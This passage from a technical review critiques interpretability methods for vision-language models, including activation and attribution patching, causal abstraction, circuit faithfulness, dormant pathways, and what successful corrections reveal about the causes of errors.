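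The choice of donors is a much bigger problem. Suppose the photograph contains a cone and the model wrongly says "no". The true answer is "yes", so the donor must be a question whose true answer is "no". The model answered the donor question correctly, so that run also ended in "no". The patch therefore copies an activation from one run that ended in "no" into another, but counts as a success only if the answer becomes "yes". If the middle layers do drive the answer, this patch should reinforce the mistake, so we should expect a result of zero whether or not the model uses the signal.

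Requiring opposite answers made sense because a donor that ended in "yes" could carry its own "yes" into the new run, which would reveal nothing about the cone. But with only two possible answers, a donor that avoids this problem will always favour the wrong answer.

Counting corrections is also the wrong measure for this hypothesis, which holds that the "yes" signal is already present in the original run but is weaker than the "no" signal. Removing it should make "yes" even less likely and leave the answer unchanged. A better test would measure whether the logit of "yes" falls when the vector is replaced, and whether it falls further than with an unrelated vector of the same size.

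The choice of positions weakened the test further. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's activations are the same in every run with the same opening, and patching them changes nothing. Patching the last image token isn't much better when the image comes before the question, because its activations can't depend on which object the question is about.

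The remaining position is the last text token, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found almost no effect. Zhang calls these patches "layer-level", but each one replaces a single position in a layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found their large effects when they replaced all the image positions, which Zhang never did, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

He also patched individual attention heads and reports no corrections in 12,600 patched runs on Qwen2.5-VL. However, the stated design of 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs would require 100,800 runs. The appendix is also inconsistent, giving both zero corrections everywhere and one correction in 50 at one location. Even without these discrepancies, the large number of runs would add little independent evidence, because they reuse about 50 pairs with the same kind of donor.

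### The right answer, or just "yes"?

The claim that the middle layers contain the right answer in most errors is also open to question. Zhang reports that they contained it in 95 to 100 per cent of cases where the model wrongly said "no", but in fewer than 5 per cent of those where it wrongly said "yes". A model whose middle layers favoured "yes" for every question would produce this pattern without encoding anything about the object.

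For LLaVA, the published counts fit that explanation very well. The model wrongly said "no" 148 times and "yes" 52 times. The right answer appeared in the middle layers for all 148 of the wrong "no" answers and for about one of the 52 wrong "yes" answers. The 74.5 per cent figure is therefore almost exactly the share of errors for which the right answer was "yes" (74 per cent).

The evidence for the other two models is inconsistent. According to the class counts, a middle layer ranked "no" first in 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers and 16 of InternVL3's 116, both well above 5 per cent. By the same counts, the right answer appeared in at most 88 per cent of Qwen's errors and 50 per cent of InternVL3's, below the headline figures of 91.0 and 68.5 per cent. Zhang notes that the counts depend on the range of layers, which may explain some of the differences. A general preference for "yes" explains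 LLaVA's result well, but it can't account for all the cases in the other two models.

The criterion is also lenient. In InternVL3 the search covers 21 of the 28 layers, and an error counts as encoded if the correct answer is the top word in just one of them. If the top word switched between "yes" and "no" across those layers, every error would count. It would help to know how often "yes" is the top word in the middle layers when the model correctly answers "no".

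### The head that changed some answers

Attention head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3 was an exception. Patching it at the last text token corrected 13 of 50 errors. Zhang then tested this head on a separate sample of 50 pairs with several controls.

| Intervention | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Donor's output for layer 20, head 2 | 16 of 50 |
| Random vector of the same size | 7 of 50 |
| Zeros | 5 of 50 |
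| Layer 19, head 2 instead | 3 of 50 |
| Layer 20, head 3 instead | 0 of 50 |

The new sample matters because the most successful head in a large search may have succeeded by chance. The effect persisted in the new sample and was much larger than for the two other heads. This is good evidence that this head's output affects some of InternVL3's answers.

These corrections don't show that the head carries the right answer. The donors' own answers matched the mistakes, so copying a donor's answer can't explain the corrections. The head may instead have contributed to the mistakes, and replacing its output would then remove that influence. Replacing the output with random vectors or zeros also corrected some errors, and the difference between using the donor's output and random vectors was borderline (p = 0.056). Disruption alone could therefore account for a good part of the effect.

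Other measurements also suggest that the head does not carry a "yes" or "no" directly. When Zhang converted its output into words, neither answer was among the top five in any of 50 cases. The head directed 96 per cent of its attention to its own position and only 0.3 per cent to the image. Zhang suggests that it combines information already present at the last token, but does not assign it a specific function. He argues that finding this head proves his method can detect causal heads. The finding shows that the method can detect a head that changes the answer when disturbed, but with these donors it might still miss a head that carried the right answer.

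### A different donor in the same model

Li and colleagues also studied LLaVA-1.5-7B with yes-or-no questions about objects, but they took the replacement activations from a clean run on the same photograph. They added noise to the whole image for each of 500 COCO photographs, then restored the clean activations of one type of component at a time, in one layer and one group of tokens.

At the last token, Li and colleagues found that restoring the attention output had a strong effect in the middle layers, and that restoring the whole residual-stream vector was most effective in layers 18 to 31. Zhang found no corrections at this position in layers 12 to 24 of the same model. The overlap in layers supports the explanation that Zhang's null result came from his donors rather than from an inactive position. The comparison is indirect because Li and colleagues measured changes in probability,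 which are easier to detect than changed answers, and didn't start from the model's natural errors.

Some of the recovery in late layers is also unavoidable. After the last layer, the vector at the last token determines the next word, so restoring it there must restore the clean answer. Restoring this vector is informative only in earlier layers, where other positions can still affect the answer.

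These questions asked only about objects that were in the photographs, so the right answer was always "yes". A component that favoured "yes" for any clear photograph would look the same as one that recognised the object. Questions about absent objects would help tell the two apart.

### How the alteration affects the result

Adding noise to a whole photograph changes far more than the object the question is about. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) instead altered only the relevant region, for example by turning a wooden chair into a metal one. They selected 12,647 questions about attributes, objects and relations, then restored activations and measured how much the original answer's logit changed.

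To check how much each method disturbed the photograph, they compared the output of LLaVA's vision encoder before and after the change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For questions about colour, similarity averaged 0.92 with local edits, 0.60 with masking and between 0.34 and 0.88 with Gaussian noise, depending on its strength. The local edits were therefore less likely to push the model into an unusual state.

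The layers that mattered depended on what the edit changed. Wang and colleagues found that the models linked image and text information about objects mainly in layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations mainly in layers 9 to 15. A patching result about whether a cone is present therefore may not apply to which side it is on.

They kept only cases in which the model gave the original answer before the edit and a different one afterwards. They describe the second answer as a failure, but it can be correct. Once the wooden chair has become metal, "no" is the right answer to "Is the chair made of wood?" In such cases, patching traces how the model responds correctly to the edit and doesn't explain why it makes mistakes.

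The type of damage can matter even when researchers replace the same kind of activation. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) damaged images with either diffusion noise or blur, then restored individual image patches inside vision encoders. The largest recovery rate for each example, averaged across examples, was 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur for Qwen-2.5, and 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur for LLaVA-1.5. On these figures, the ranking of the two models by their most influential patch depends on the type of damage, though the results with noise varied a lot between runs.

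S and colleagues also asked whether the influential patches lie on the object in question. In CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, the correlation between a patch's effect and its overlap with the object was only 0.062 across 100 samples. They conclude that the most influential patches are often outside the object.

Their measure of overlap makes this harder to judge. It divides the area that the patch and the object's box share by the total area they cover. A patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One patch they give as an example of a mismatch recovered 0.718 of the score and had an overlap of 0.049, so it could have been entirely inside the object's box. Other influential patches had no overlap, which is clearer evidence of a mismatch. But attention inside the encoder mixes information between patches, so a vector at one position may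 hold information about another part of the photograph.

### A cheaper approximation

Activation patching needs a separate run for every combination of layer, position and component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that models use in training to find out how each internal value affects the result. The estimate for an activation a is

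effect ≈ (a_clean − a_altered) · ∇M,

where M is the output measure and ∇M is its gradient, the rate at which M changes as each number in the altered activation changes.

This works if the gradient stays about the same between the altered value and the clean one. Suppose the activation a is a single number that is 0 in the altered run and 2 in the clean run. If M = 3a, the gradient is 3 and the estimate is 6, which is correct. If M = a², the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0, although patching would raise M by 4.

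Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions by using synonyms or more general words, reversing directions, naming absent objects, or deleting the text. They then measured the error in the predicted movement against a recorded demonstration. Attribution patching closely matched activation patching on GR00T N1.7 but not on π0.5, so it may not be reliable on one model just because it is on another.

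In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction such as "left" had some of the largest estimated effects, even though it changed the overall pattern of activations relatively little. Wani and colleagues found the opposite in image models, where added text changed the activations a lot but often left the answer unchanged. The size of a change in the activations is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

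Wulff and Cangelosi used attribution patching to find promising layers and then checked those layers with activation patching. The check catches layers whose effect attribution patching exaggerates. But if attribution patching wrongly estimates a layer's effect as close to zero, as in the example with a², that layer may never be checked.

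## What a mechanistic explanation must show beyond a causal effect

When Zhang replaced the output of one attention head in InternVL3, some of the model's answers changed, but he could not say what the head computes. Many patching results have the same limitation. If patching an activation changes the answer to the traffic cone question, that activation might encode the cone's position, which object the question is about, or the answer "yes" itself.

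Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found a way to tell such possibilities apart. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of one of them, identified by its position relative to another. In their example, the right answer was red, the colour of the first square. They then took the residual stream at the last token of a second run, which had different colours and a different question, and copied it into the first run. The right answer in the second run was black, the colour of the third square.

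If the copied vector holds the finished answer, the model should answer "black". If it holds only a position, the model should answer with the colour of the third square in the original picture, which is blue. Patches up to layer 19 left the answer red, patches in layers 20 to 22 changed it to blue, and patches in later layers changed it to black. The vector therefore affects the answer at both layer 21 and layer 24, but it carries a position at layer 21 and the finished answer at layer 24. The experiment could detect this difference because each hypothesis predicted a different colour.

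A mechanistic explanation must specify a role like this for each part and how the parts are connected. It must also predict the results of interventions that weren't used to construct it. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes models of how a mechanism could work from models of how it actually works. An account that merely fits the experiments already done may only describe how the mechanism could work.

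### Causal abstraction and the cone question

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states these requirements precisely. It compares the network with a high-level model whose few variables a person can understand. An alignment assigns a group of activations to each variable and specifies which activations correspond to each of its values.

The test is an interchange intervention, which uses a base input and a source input. In the high-level model, the researcher sets one variable to the value it has for the source input and works out the answer for the base input. In the network, the researcher patches the matching activations from the source run into the base run. The result supports the high-level model if the two answers agree, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which they do. Unlike ordinary patching, this test compares the effect of each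 patch with a prediction from the high-level model.

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) divides the task of answering questions about left and right into two parts that suit the cone example. The model has to find where the objects are and register which object the question is about. Let S be the object on the left and T the object asked about. The high-level model answers "yes" if S and T are the same and "no" otherwise.

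In the base input, the cone (T) is on the right and the question is "Is the cone to the left of the car (S)?", so the answer should be "no". The table shows what the base run should answer after a patch from each of three sources, depending on what the patched activations hold.

| Source photograph and question | Source answer | If they hold S | If they hold T | If they hold the finished answer |
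|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone on the left; "Is the car to the left of the cone?" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cone on the right; "Is the car to the left of the cone?" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cone on the left; "Is the cone to the left of the car?" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Under each hypothesis, the patch changes the answer for two of the three sources. Counting changed answers therefore cannot distinguish the hypotheses, but the pattern across the rows identifies what the activations hold.

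The choice of variables also matters. Geiger and colleagues draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who treats a cause as something whose manipulation would change the effect, and on the related idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In an example they take from Stephen Yablo, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, the cone's exact coordinates are the wrong variable if the answer stays the same as long as the cone is to the right of the car.

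This high-level model always answers correctly, so it can't explain why the original model answered "yes". Explaining the error would require a high-level model that also gives the wrong answer for that photograph, perhaps because a language prior overrides S. Researchers would then have to test this new high-level model on the original model's mistakes. Song et al. and Cui, Prakash et al. ran their patching experiments on questions that the models had answered correctly, so those experiments mainly explain successes.

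### Connections between the parts

Song and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral on pictures in which two objects had swapped places, and copied in activations from the original pictures. This restored the original answer when they copied activations at the image tokens in early to middle layers, at the words for the two objects in the middle layers, or at the last token in late layers. The order suggests that position information travels from the image to the object words and then to the answer.

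To test the first link, they replaced image tokens with those from the swapped picture and checked whether the position information at the object words also changed. Replacing all the image tokens changed the position information and, averaged over layers, 51 to 69 per cent of the answers. But replacing them all in the earliest layers is almost the same as showing the model the other picture, so a narrower patch, covering only the objects and the strips of the image they lay in, is more informative. It shifted the position information 38 to 51 per cent as much as the full patch did, but changed only 34 per cent of LLaVA's answers, 12 per cent of InternVL3.5's and 5 per cent of Pixtral's.

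They tested the second link by editing the activations at the object words, which also changed the models' answers. Each link has support, but the image could still affect the answer mainly by another route, for instance if information passes directly from the image to the last token. One way to check is to replace the image tokens while holding the activations at the object words at their original values. If the answer still changes, the chain doesn't account for all of the image's effect.

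Cui and colleagues, who edited the position codes, suggest a longer chain from those codes through the visual tokens to the middle layers of the language model, but say they have not tested it as a whole. Abdelsalam and colleagues recommend path patching for such questions because it tests whether information reaches a later position through particular components.

### A circuit and its faithfulness tests

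A circuit is a small part of the network that is supposed to carry out a particular task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B to find out why such models do better when a task comes as text than as an image. They used five tasks, each with an image version and a text version, including counting objects, simple arithmetic and naming the colour of an object in a given position.

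They scored each attention head and each neuron in the feed-forward networks with a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs. This reduces the error when the gradient changes between them. In the earlier example with M = a², averaging the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 gives an estimate of 4.8 instead of 0, closer to the true effect of 4.

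They then kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of all the others with those from a prompt that has a different answer. Let d be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (d with only the circuit intact − d with everything replaced) / (d in the full model − d with everything replaced).

If d is 4 in the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness F is 5/6, or about 0.83. Nikankin and colleagues chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.80. On average, these circuits contained 7 per cent of the components for text tasks and 15 per cent for image tasks.

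A high score means that the circuit alone is, on average, nearly enough to separate the two answers, although a circuit could score highly while favouring a third answer. The score also does not show that the model needs the circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025), which studies language models, describes the usual test for this, in which researchers disable the circuit, keep everything else, and check that faithfulness falls sharply.

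The image and text circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components. To find out whether different components did the same job, Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into parts that process the data (the image or its text equivalent), the question and the final token. They then swapped the parts between the two circuits. Swapping the question or final-token parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the level of randomly chosen components. They conclude that the important difference is in how the model processes the image.

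They also used this account to predict the effect of a new intervention. The activations at the image tokens resembled those of the matching text only in late layers, which they thought was too late to help the model answer. Moving late activations back to earlier layers should therefore raise accuracy on images, and it did, by 4.6 points on average. They chose the best layers from a large set of combinations (up to 585 for a model with 28 layers), which may have inflated the gain. The same procedure usually helped less on text, as they expected, but accuracy on text was already higher, so it had less room to improve.

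This is good evidence about where image and text processing differ, but it is far from a full mechanism. The roles of the three parts are described only broadly, as processing the data, the question or the final token. The circuits are also sets of components, without tested connections between them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that researchers had developed and tested the main methods for finding such connections only on language models, and it extends those methods to vision transformers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws a graph of connected features for Gemma-3-4B, but it traces the features in a replacement model trained to imitate the original's feed-forward networks, and human experts derive the final circuit.

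### Several mechanisms can fit the same evidence

The swapping experiment also suggests that a task can have more than one adequate circuit. The components that process the question in the text circuit worked almost as well in the image circuit as that circuit's own, although the two sets overlapped by only 12 per cent.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The cone question has almost the same structure, but "yes" requires S and T to match, while an XOR output of 1 requires the inputs to differ.

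In one study, researchers examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, with a total of 159 alignments with neurons.

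These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, since the same algorithm in a different set of neurons counts as a separate explanation. More seriously, two different algorithms passed the same causal test. For the cone question, one algorithm might compare S and T directly. Another might have one detector for "cone on the left and asked about" and a second for "car on the left and asked about", and answer "yes" if either is active. Both make the same predictions throughout the table above, so only interventions on the detectors could distinguish them.

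Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced this number, and real multimodal models learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale must show why.

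They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable when the competing accounts match on everything a user needs to know. It is less satisfactory for diagnosing the cone error, because two accounts can predict the same result for every tested intervention and still place the fault in different parts of the network.

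### A patch can open a pathway the model does not use

Researchers often patch only one direction in an activation vector, because the vector holds many kinds of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that patching a single direction can produce a misleading effect.

In the earlier example, the activation is (3, 1) when the cone is on the right and (3, −1) when it is on the left. The next layer uses only the first number, so replacing the whole activation with the other one has no effect. Now suppose a researcher patches the right-hand activation with the left-hand one, but only along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise or fall by the same amount. The difference between the two activations is (0, −2), and its component along the diagonal is (−1, −1), so the patched activation is (2, 0). The first number is now 2 instead of 3,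 which never happens in an ordinary run, so the answer may change.

The patch only appears to have found where the model uses the cone's side. It has combined two numbers, one that varies with the side but has no effect and one that has an effect but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the second a dormant pathway. They found a real case in a language model that had to choose between two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7 per cent, while patching the layer's whole activation increased it by 8 per cent.

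Checking that the edit is small does not reveal the problem. In the example, the diagonal edit has a length of about 1.4, less than the ordinary difference of 2 between the two activations. Comparing the patch with a replacement of the whole activation is a better check, but a mismatch only suggests a problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching a direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at the same location.

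Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation found this way lets people predict and manipulate the model, whether or not it describes the usual pathway. This is a good defence if the aim is to steer the model, but it doesn't help explain the original "yes" about the cone, because a pathway that was dormant in that run cannot have caused the mistake.

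### The case for each approach

Behavioural tests need only inputs and outputs, so outside researchers can use them on closed models such as GPT-5.4, whose activations they cannot see. They also measure the behaviour that users encounter, and well-designed ones can reveal a lot. For example, Song and colleagues asked models about a scene, then swapped the objects or reversed their roles in the question. Two language models given descriptions of the scenes scored 50 per cent on the original questions, but neither got both questions in any pair right, because they nearly always answered "left" or "above".

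The best argument for internal tests is that different faults can produce the same answers, as with the two models that respond identically to a blank image. Similarly, in the two-variable version of the cone question, one model might represent the cone on the wrong side of the car, while another represents the positions correctly but mixes up which object the question is about. Both would answer "yes" when asked whether the cone is to the left of the car, and "no" when asked whether the car is to the left of the cone.

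If researchers had reliably identified the activations that hold S, they could replace them with the activations from a similar photograph that shows the cone on the right and about which the model had answered correctly. This should correct the first model's answer but not the second's, because the second model already has the right value of S.

Most internal studies use open models, often with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The multimodal models in this section have 2 to 12 billion, except for one with 72 billion that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched. The tasks are usually simple. Nikankin and colleagues used only questions with one-word answers, and avoided harder visual reasoning because open models struggled with it. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found the same sequence of position and then colour in five models from three families, so it is probably not specific to one model. But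 this is still weak evidence about a much larger closed model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

For a closed model, researchers could instead ask "Which object is on the left?", a question with no roles to confuse. A wrong answer would suggest that the model has the positions wrong, while a right answer would suggest that it confused the roles in the original question, unless it handles the simpler question differently.

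## What a successful correction says about the cause

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language prior made the model answer "yes" when asked whether the traffic cone was to the left of the car. She tells the model to ignore what is usually true and look carefully at the picture, and its answer changes to "no". This shows that the language prior caused the error only if the instruction could not have corrected an error with a different cause.

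This instruction may have weakened the prior, led the model to extract more information from a blurred part of the photograph, or made it more reluctant to say "yes" to anything. Any of these could have corrected the answer, because reversing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always gives the right one.

Even a remedy that works best on its intended source can mislead. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 50 come from weak visual evidence, 30 from a language prior and 20 from a wrongly assigned relation. A prompt that asks the model to describe the objects' positions first corrects 60 per cent of the relation errors and 30 per cent of the others. That makes 12 corrected relation errors and 24 corrected errors of other kinds. The prompt is twice as effective on relation errors, yet two thirds of the errors it corrects have another source. In general,

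P(source S | corrected) = P(corrected | S) × P(S) / P(corrected).

A successful correction is strong evidence that S caused the error only if the remedy rarely corrects errors with other causes, or if S was already the likely cause. A failed correction doesn't rule out S, since the prompt left 8 of the 20 relation errors uncorrected.

### Fix rate and break rate

A remedy can also spoil answers that were right. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a is the accuracy before the correction, the model keeps a(1 − Break) of its right answers and gains (1 − a)Fix from its wrong ones. Adding the two gives

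accuracy after correction = a + (1 − a)Fix − a(Break).

When a model is usually right, a correction can break more answers than it can fix. At 76.6 per cent accuracy, it has to fix about 3.3 per cent of the wrong answers to offset each 1 per cent of right answers it breaks.

Prakash and colleagues used these rates to test whether V, L and A can help choose a correction. Their generic prompt told the model to think step by step. Their matched policy rescaled the three scores and chose a remedy according to the dominant one. When V was dominant, it enlarged and sharpened the image and left the question unchanged. When L was dominant, it told the model not to guess from common sense. When A was dominant, it first asked for a description of the image or, on VSR, a list of the objects and their spatial relationship.

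In the table, the fix rates for all outputs are calculated from the formula, and the counts for Qwen3-VL are calculated from the published percentages and the 340 questions in VSR.

| | No correction | Generic prompt | Matched remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs: accuracy | 76.6% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| All outputs: right answers broken | – | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| All outputs: wrong answers fixed | – | about 10% | about 10% |
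| Qwen3-VL on VSR: accuracy | 87.4% | 76.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-VL on VSR: right answers broken | – | 46 of 297 (15.5%) | 8 of 297 (2.7%) |
| Qwen3-VL on VSR: wrong answers fixed | – | 8 of 43 | 9 of 43 |

Applying no correction worked best overall. The matched remedies did better than the generic prompt in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and better than no correction in 8.

The fix rates matter most for the question of causes, because if the scores identified the source of an error, a remedy aimed at that source should fix more errors than a generic prompt. The matched remedies fixed nearly the same number, with just one more on Qwen3-VL. Nearly all of their advantage on that model came from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones, and those answers had no error to diagnose.

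The generic prompt may have been a poor fit for the task. It asked the model to think step by step, while the original VSR prompt asked for only "True" or "False". Since the models could write at most 128 tokens, some replies may also have ended before giving an answer. Sharpening an image without changing the question avoids both problems, whether or not weak visual evidence caused the failures.

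Researchers could test whether the scores contribute anything by assigning the same three remedies, in the same proportions, to questions at random. Prakash and colleagues compare their policy only with the generic prompt and with no correction. An additional test on 6,561 outputs from four settings again compared it with generic step-by-step reasoning. The matched policy was 3.54 points more accurate and its break rate was 5.12 points lower, but this doesn't show that matching the remedy to the score matters.

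Another problem is that the remedy for a high A is almost the same as the prompt used to measure A. Outside VSR, A is high mainly when the answer changes after the model describes the image. In those cases, the remedy asks the model to describe the image and answer again. On a yes-or-no question, this will tend to correct a wrong answer and make a right one wrong, whatever caused the original answer.

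Prakash and colleagues do not present these results as validation of the scores. They call the choice of remedies a secondary application and claim only that it can be safer than giving every question the same reasoning prompt.

### Directing attention to the object

Veikherman and colleagues tested the prediction that making a model attend more to an object should help more when the model has encoded the right colour, material or shape but failed to use it than when that information is missing.

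The correction increased the attention from every text token to the patches inside the object's hand-drawn box. At every layer and attention head, it added 2 to the scores of those patches before the model turned the scores into attention weights. This multiplies the patches' weights by about 7.4 before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. An object that originally received 5 per cent of a token's attention would then receive about 28 per cent.

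The change corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence for the right answer, and 12 per cent of the other errors. It also made 4.74 per cent of the right answers wrong. Veikherman and colleagues added 2 instead of 3 to limit this damage, since adding 3 would have made 9.99 per cent of them wrong.

This is better evidence than a single overall fix rate, because the hypothesis predicted which errors would be easier to correct. But the two groups may differ in other ways. When the probe detects evidence for "red", the model may already rate "red" as nearly as likely as the answer it gives, and almost any disturbance could then switch the answer to "red".

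A matched control would apply the same increase to another region of the same size. If it corrected 5 per cent of errors in both groups, attention to the object itself would account for about 20 points in the group with detected evidence and 7 points in the other, which would support the hypothesis. If the control instead corrected 18 per cent of errors in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, the effect specific to the object would be about 7 points in both, and the original two-to-one difference would show only that some errors are easier to disturb. Veikherman and colleagues report no control of this kind.

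Even with such a control, knowing whether a correction worked would barely change the diagnosis of any single error. Suppose the probe detects evidence in 80 per cent of all errors. With the published correction rates, it would have detected evidence in 89 per cent of the corrected errors and 77 per cent of the uncorrected ones.

The intervention also gives the model new information, because the box shows where the object is. If the model describes a red traffic light as green, it may have attended to another light, or it may have encoded the red and failed to use it. Extra attention to the right place could correct either mistake.

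### When the remedy repeats the definition

Zhang reports a much larger difference between two categories of error. On LLaVA-1.5, his correction reversed 85.9 per cent of the errors he calls "encoded but disconnected" and none of those he calls "prior override". He presents such effects as evidence that the categories are "mechanistically real".

The correction, called Re-Promote, uses the logit lens to get a score for each word at a middle layer. It multiplies these scores by a constant, α, and adds them to the model's final scores:

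new score = final score + α × middle-layer score.

Zhang's categories already depend on the middle layers. He treats "yes" as LLaVA's prior answer, so he classes every wrong "yes" as a prior override. He classes a wrong "no" as encoded but disconnected if the right answer, "yes", is the top word in at least one middle layer, and as a perception failure otherwise. The invented scores below show what happens when α is 1.

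| Category and right answer | Final scores | Middle-layer scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded but disconnected, "yes" | yes 4, no 5 | yes 3, no 1 | yes 7, no 6 |
| Prior override, "no" | yes 5, no 4 | yes 3, no 1 | yes 8, no 5 |

The middle-layer scores are the same in both rows. Adding them corrects the wrong "no" and reinforces the wrong "yes".

The 85.9 per cent result does not follow entirely from the definition, because Re-Promote uses only one middle layer, which may not favour "yes", and α may be too small to overcome the final scores. The result therefore measures how often that layer's preference for "yes" was strong enough to reverse the answer. With a large enough α, the correction would succeed whenever the chosen layer favoured the right answer.

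The zero for prior-override errors is no more informative. Zhang's procedure gives these errors a different remedy, so Re-Promote would have no chance to correct them. If he did apply it to them, it would still be expected to fail, because in his counts the middle layers almost never ranked "no" first when LLaVA wrongly answered "yes".

Applying one intervention to every error could produce such a gap, although Zhang argues otherwise. Adding a large fixed bonus to "yes" would reverse every wrong "no" and leave every wrong "yes" unchanged. The correction rates for the two categories would then differby 100 points, without any use of the middle layers.

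The experiment also uses the answer key to select only errors for testing, so it can't measure how many correct answers Re-Promote would reverse. Suppose LLaVA answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, 425 of them with "no", and wrongly answers "no" to another 100. If Re-Promote reversed 85.9 per cent of all "no" answers, it would correct 86 errors but make 365 correct answers wrong, and accuracy would fall from 85 to about 57 per cent. This could happen if the middle layers favour "yes" for most questions, as LLaVA's errors suggest.

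For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, Zhang treats "no" as the prior answer. A prompt meant to counter this prior had an effect of about 17 to 20 percentage points on prior-override errors. On yes-or-no questions, the model wrongly answered "no" in all of these errors, so any prompt that made "yes" more likely could have corrected some of them.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

In most studies of multimodal models, nobody knows the true source of an error, so researchers can't check how often a successful repair comes with a wrong diagnosis. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, measured this in simulated biological systems whose faults they had created. The inference from repair to cause is the same as in multimodal studies, although the experiment involves no images.

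Each system has 20 genes with invented names, three external signals and three observable traits. To create a fault, the researchers fix one gene at high or low activity, or leave one signal permanently on. A language model acting as the experimenter can raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals to see how the traits change. It must name the faulty component and say how it is faulty before proposing a repair.

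All seven language models repaired more systems than they diagnosed correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 systems of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55 per cent of them and Sonnet 35 per cent. Because both models' repairs always worked, a successful repair did not show whether the diagnosis was right.

Changing one gene can compensate for a fault earlier in a gene network. Similarly, a stronger signal from the cone's position could outweigh a language prior in a multimodal model, correcting the answer without weakening the prior.

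A lack of evidence doesn't explain most of the wrong diagnoses. In 53 of the 60 systems across all difficulty levels, the available experiments could identify the fault. In 43 systems, at least one other fault fitted the initial observations but an experiment could rule it out. The language models ran at least one such experiment in 91 per cent of their sessions on these systems, yet diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30 per cent of those sessions.

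Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of earlier investigations and two possible faults. When the records included the result to expect from every experiment under each fault, the models chose the correct fault in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, this fell to between 51 and 74 per cent. Researchers who test a remedy on a multimodal model face the same task, because they need to work out beforehand what would happen if each suspected source were responsible.

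### Testing a cause in both directions

The clearest difference between correct and incorrect diagnoses was whether the language model had changed the truly faulty component in both directions, for example by raising a gene's activity in one experiment and lowering it in another.

| How the language model changed the faulty component | Sessions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 108 | 0% |
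| In one direction | 156 | 4% |
| In both directions | 156 | 71% |

All seven language models did best when they had tested both directions, but the second test may not have caused the better results. The models chose their own experiments, and a model whose early hypothesis was the right gene may have tested that gene more thoroughly for that reason. The early hypothesis could then explain both the extra test and the correct diagnosis. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some sessions to include the second test while keeping the total number of experiments the same.

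Testing in both directions is also not enough by itself to identify the cause. In one session, a language model raised, lowered and blocked a gene that was not at fault. All three results fit the true fault better than this gene, but the model identified the gene as the cause, and the model's repair still worked.

Testing a multimodal model in both directions is useful because causing errors and correcting them show different things. When Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object in each photograph, LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2 to 74.7 per cent at the strongest level. This shows that poor visibility can cause errors, but not that it explains many of the original ones. When they blurred the surroundings instead, the error rate fell only from 39.2 to 36.6 per cent, a net reduction of about one error in fifteen.

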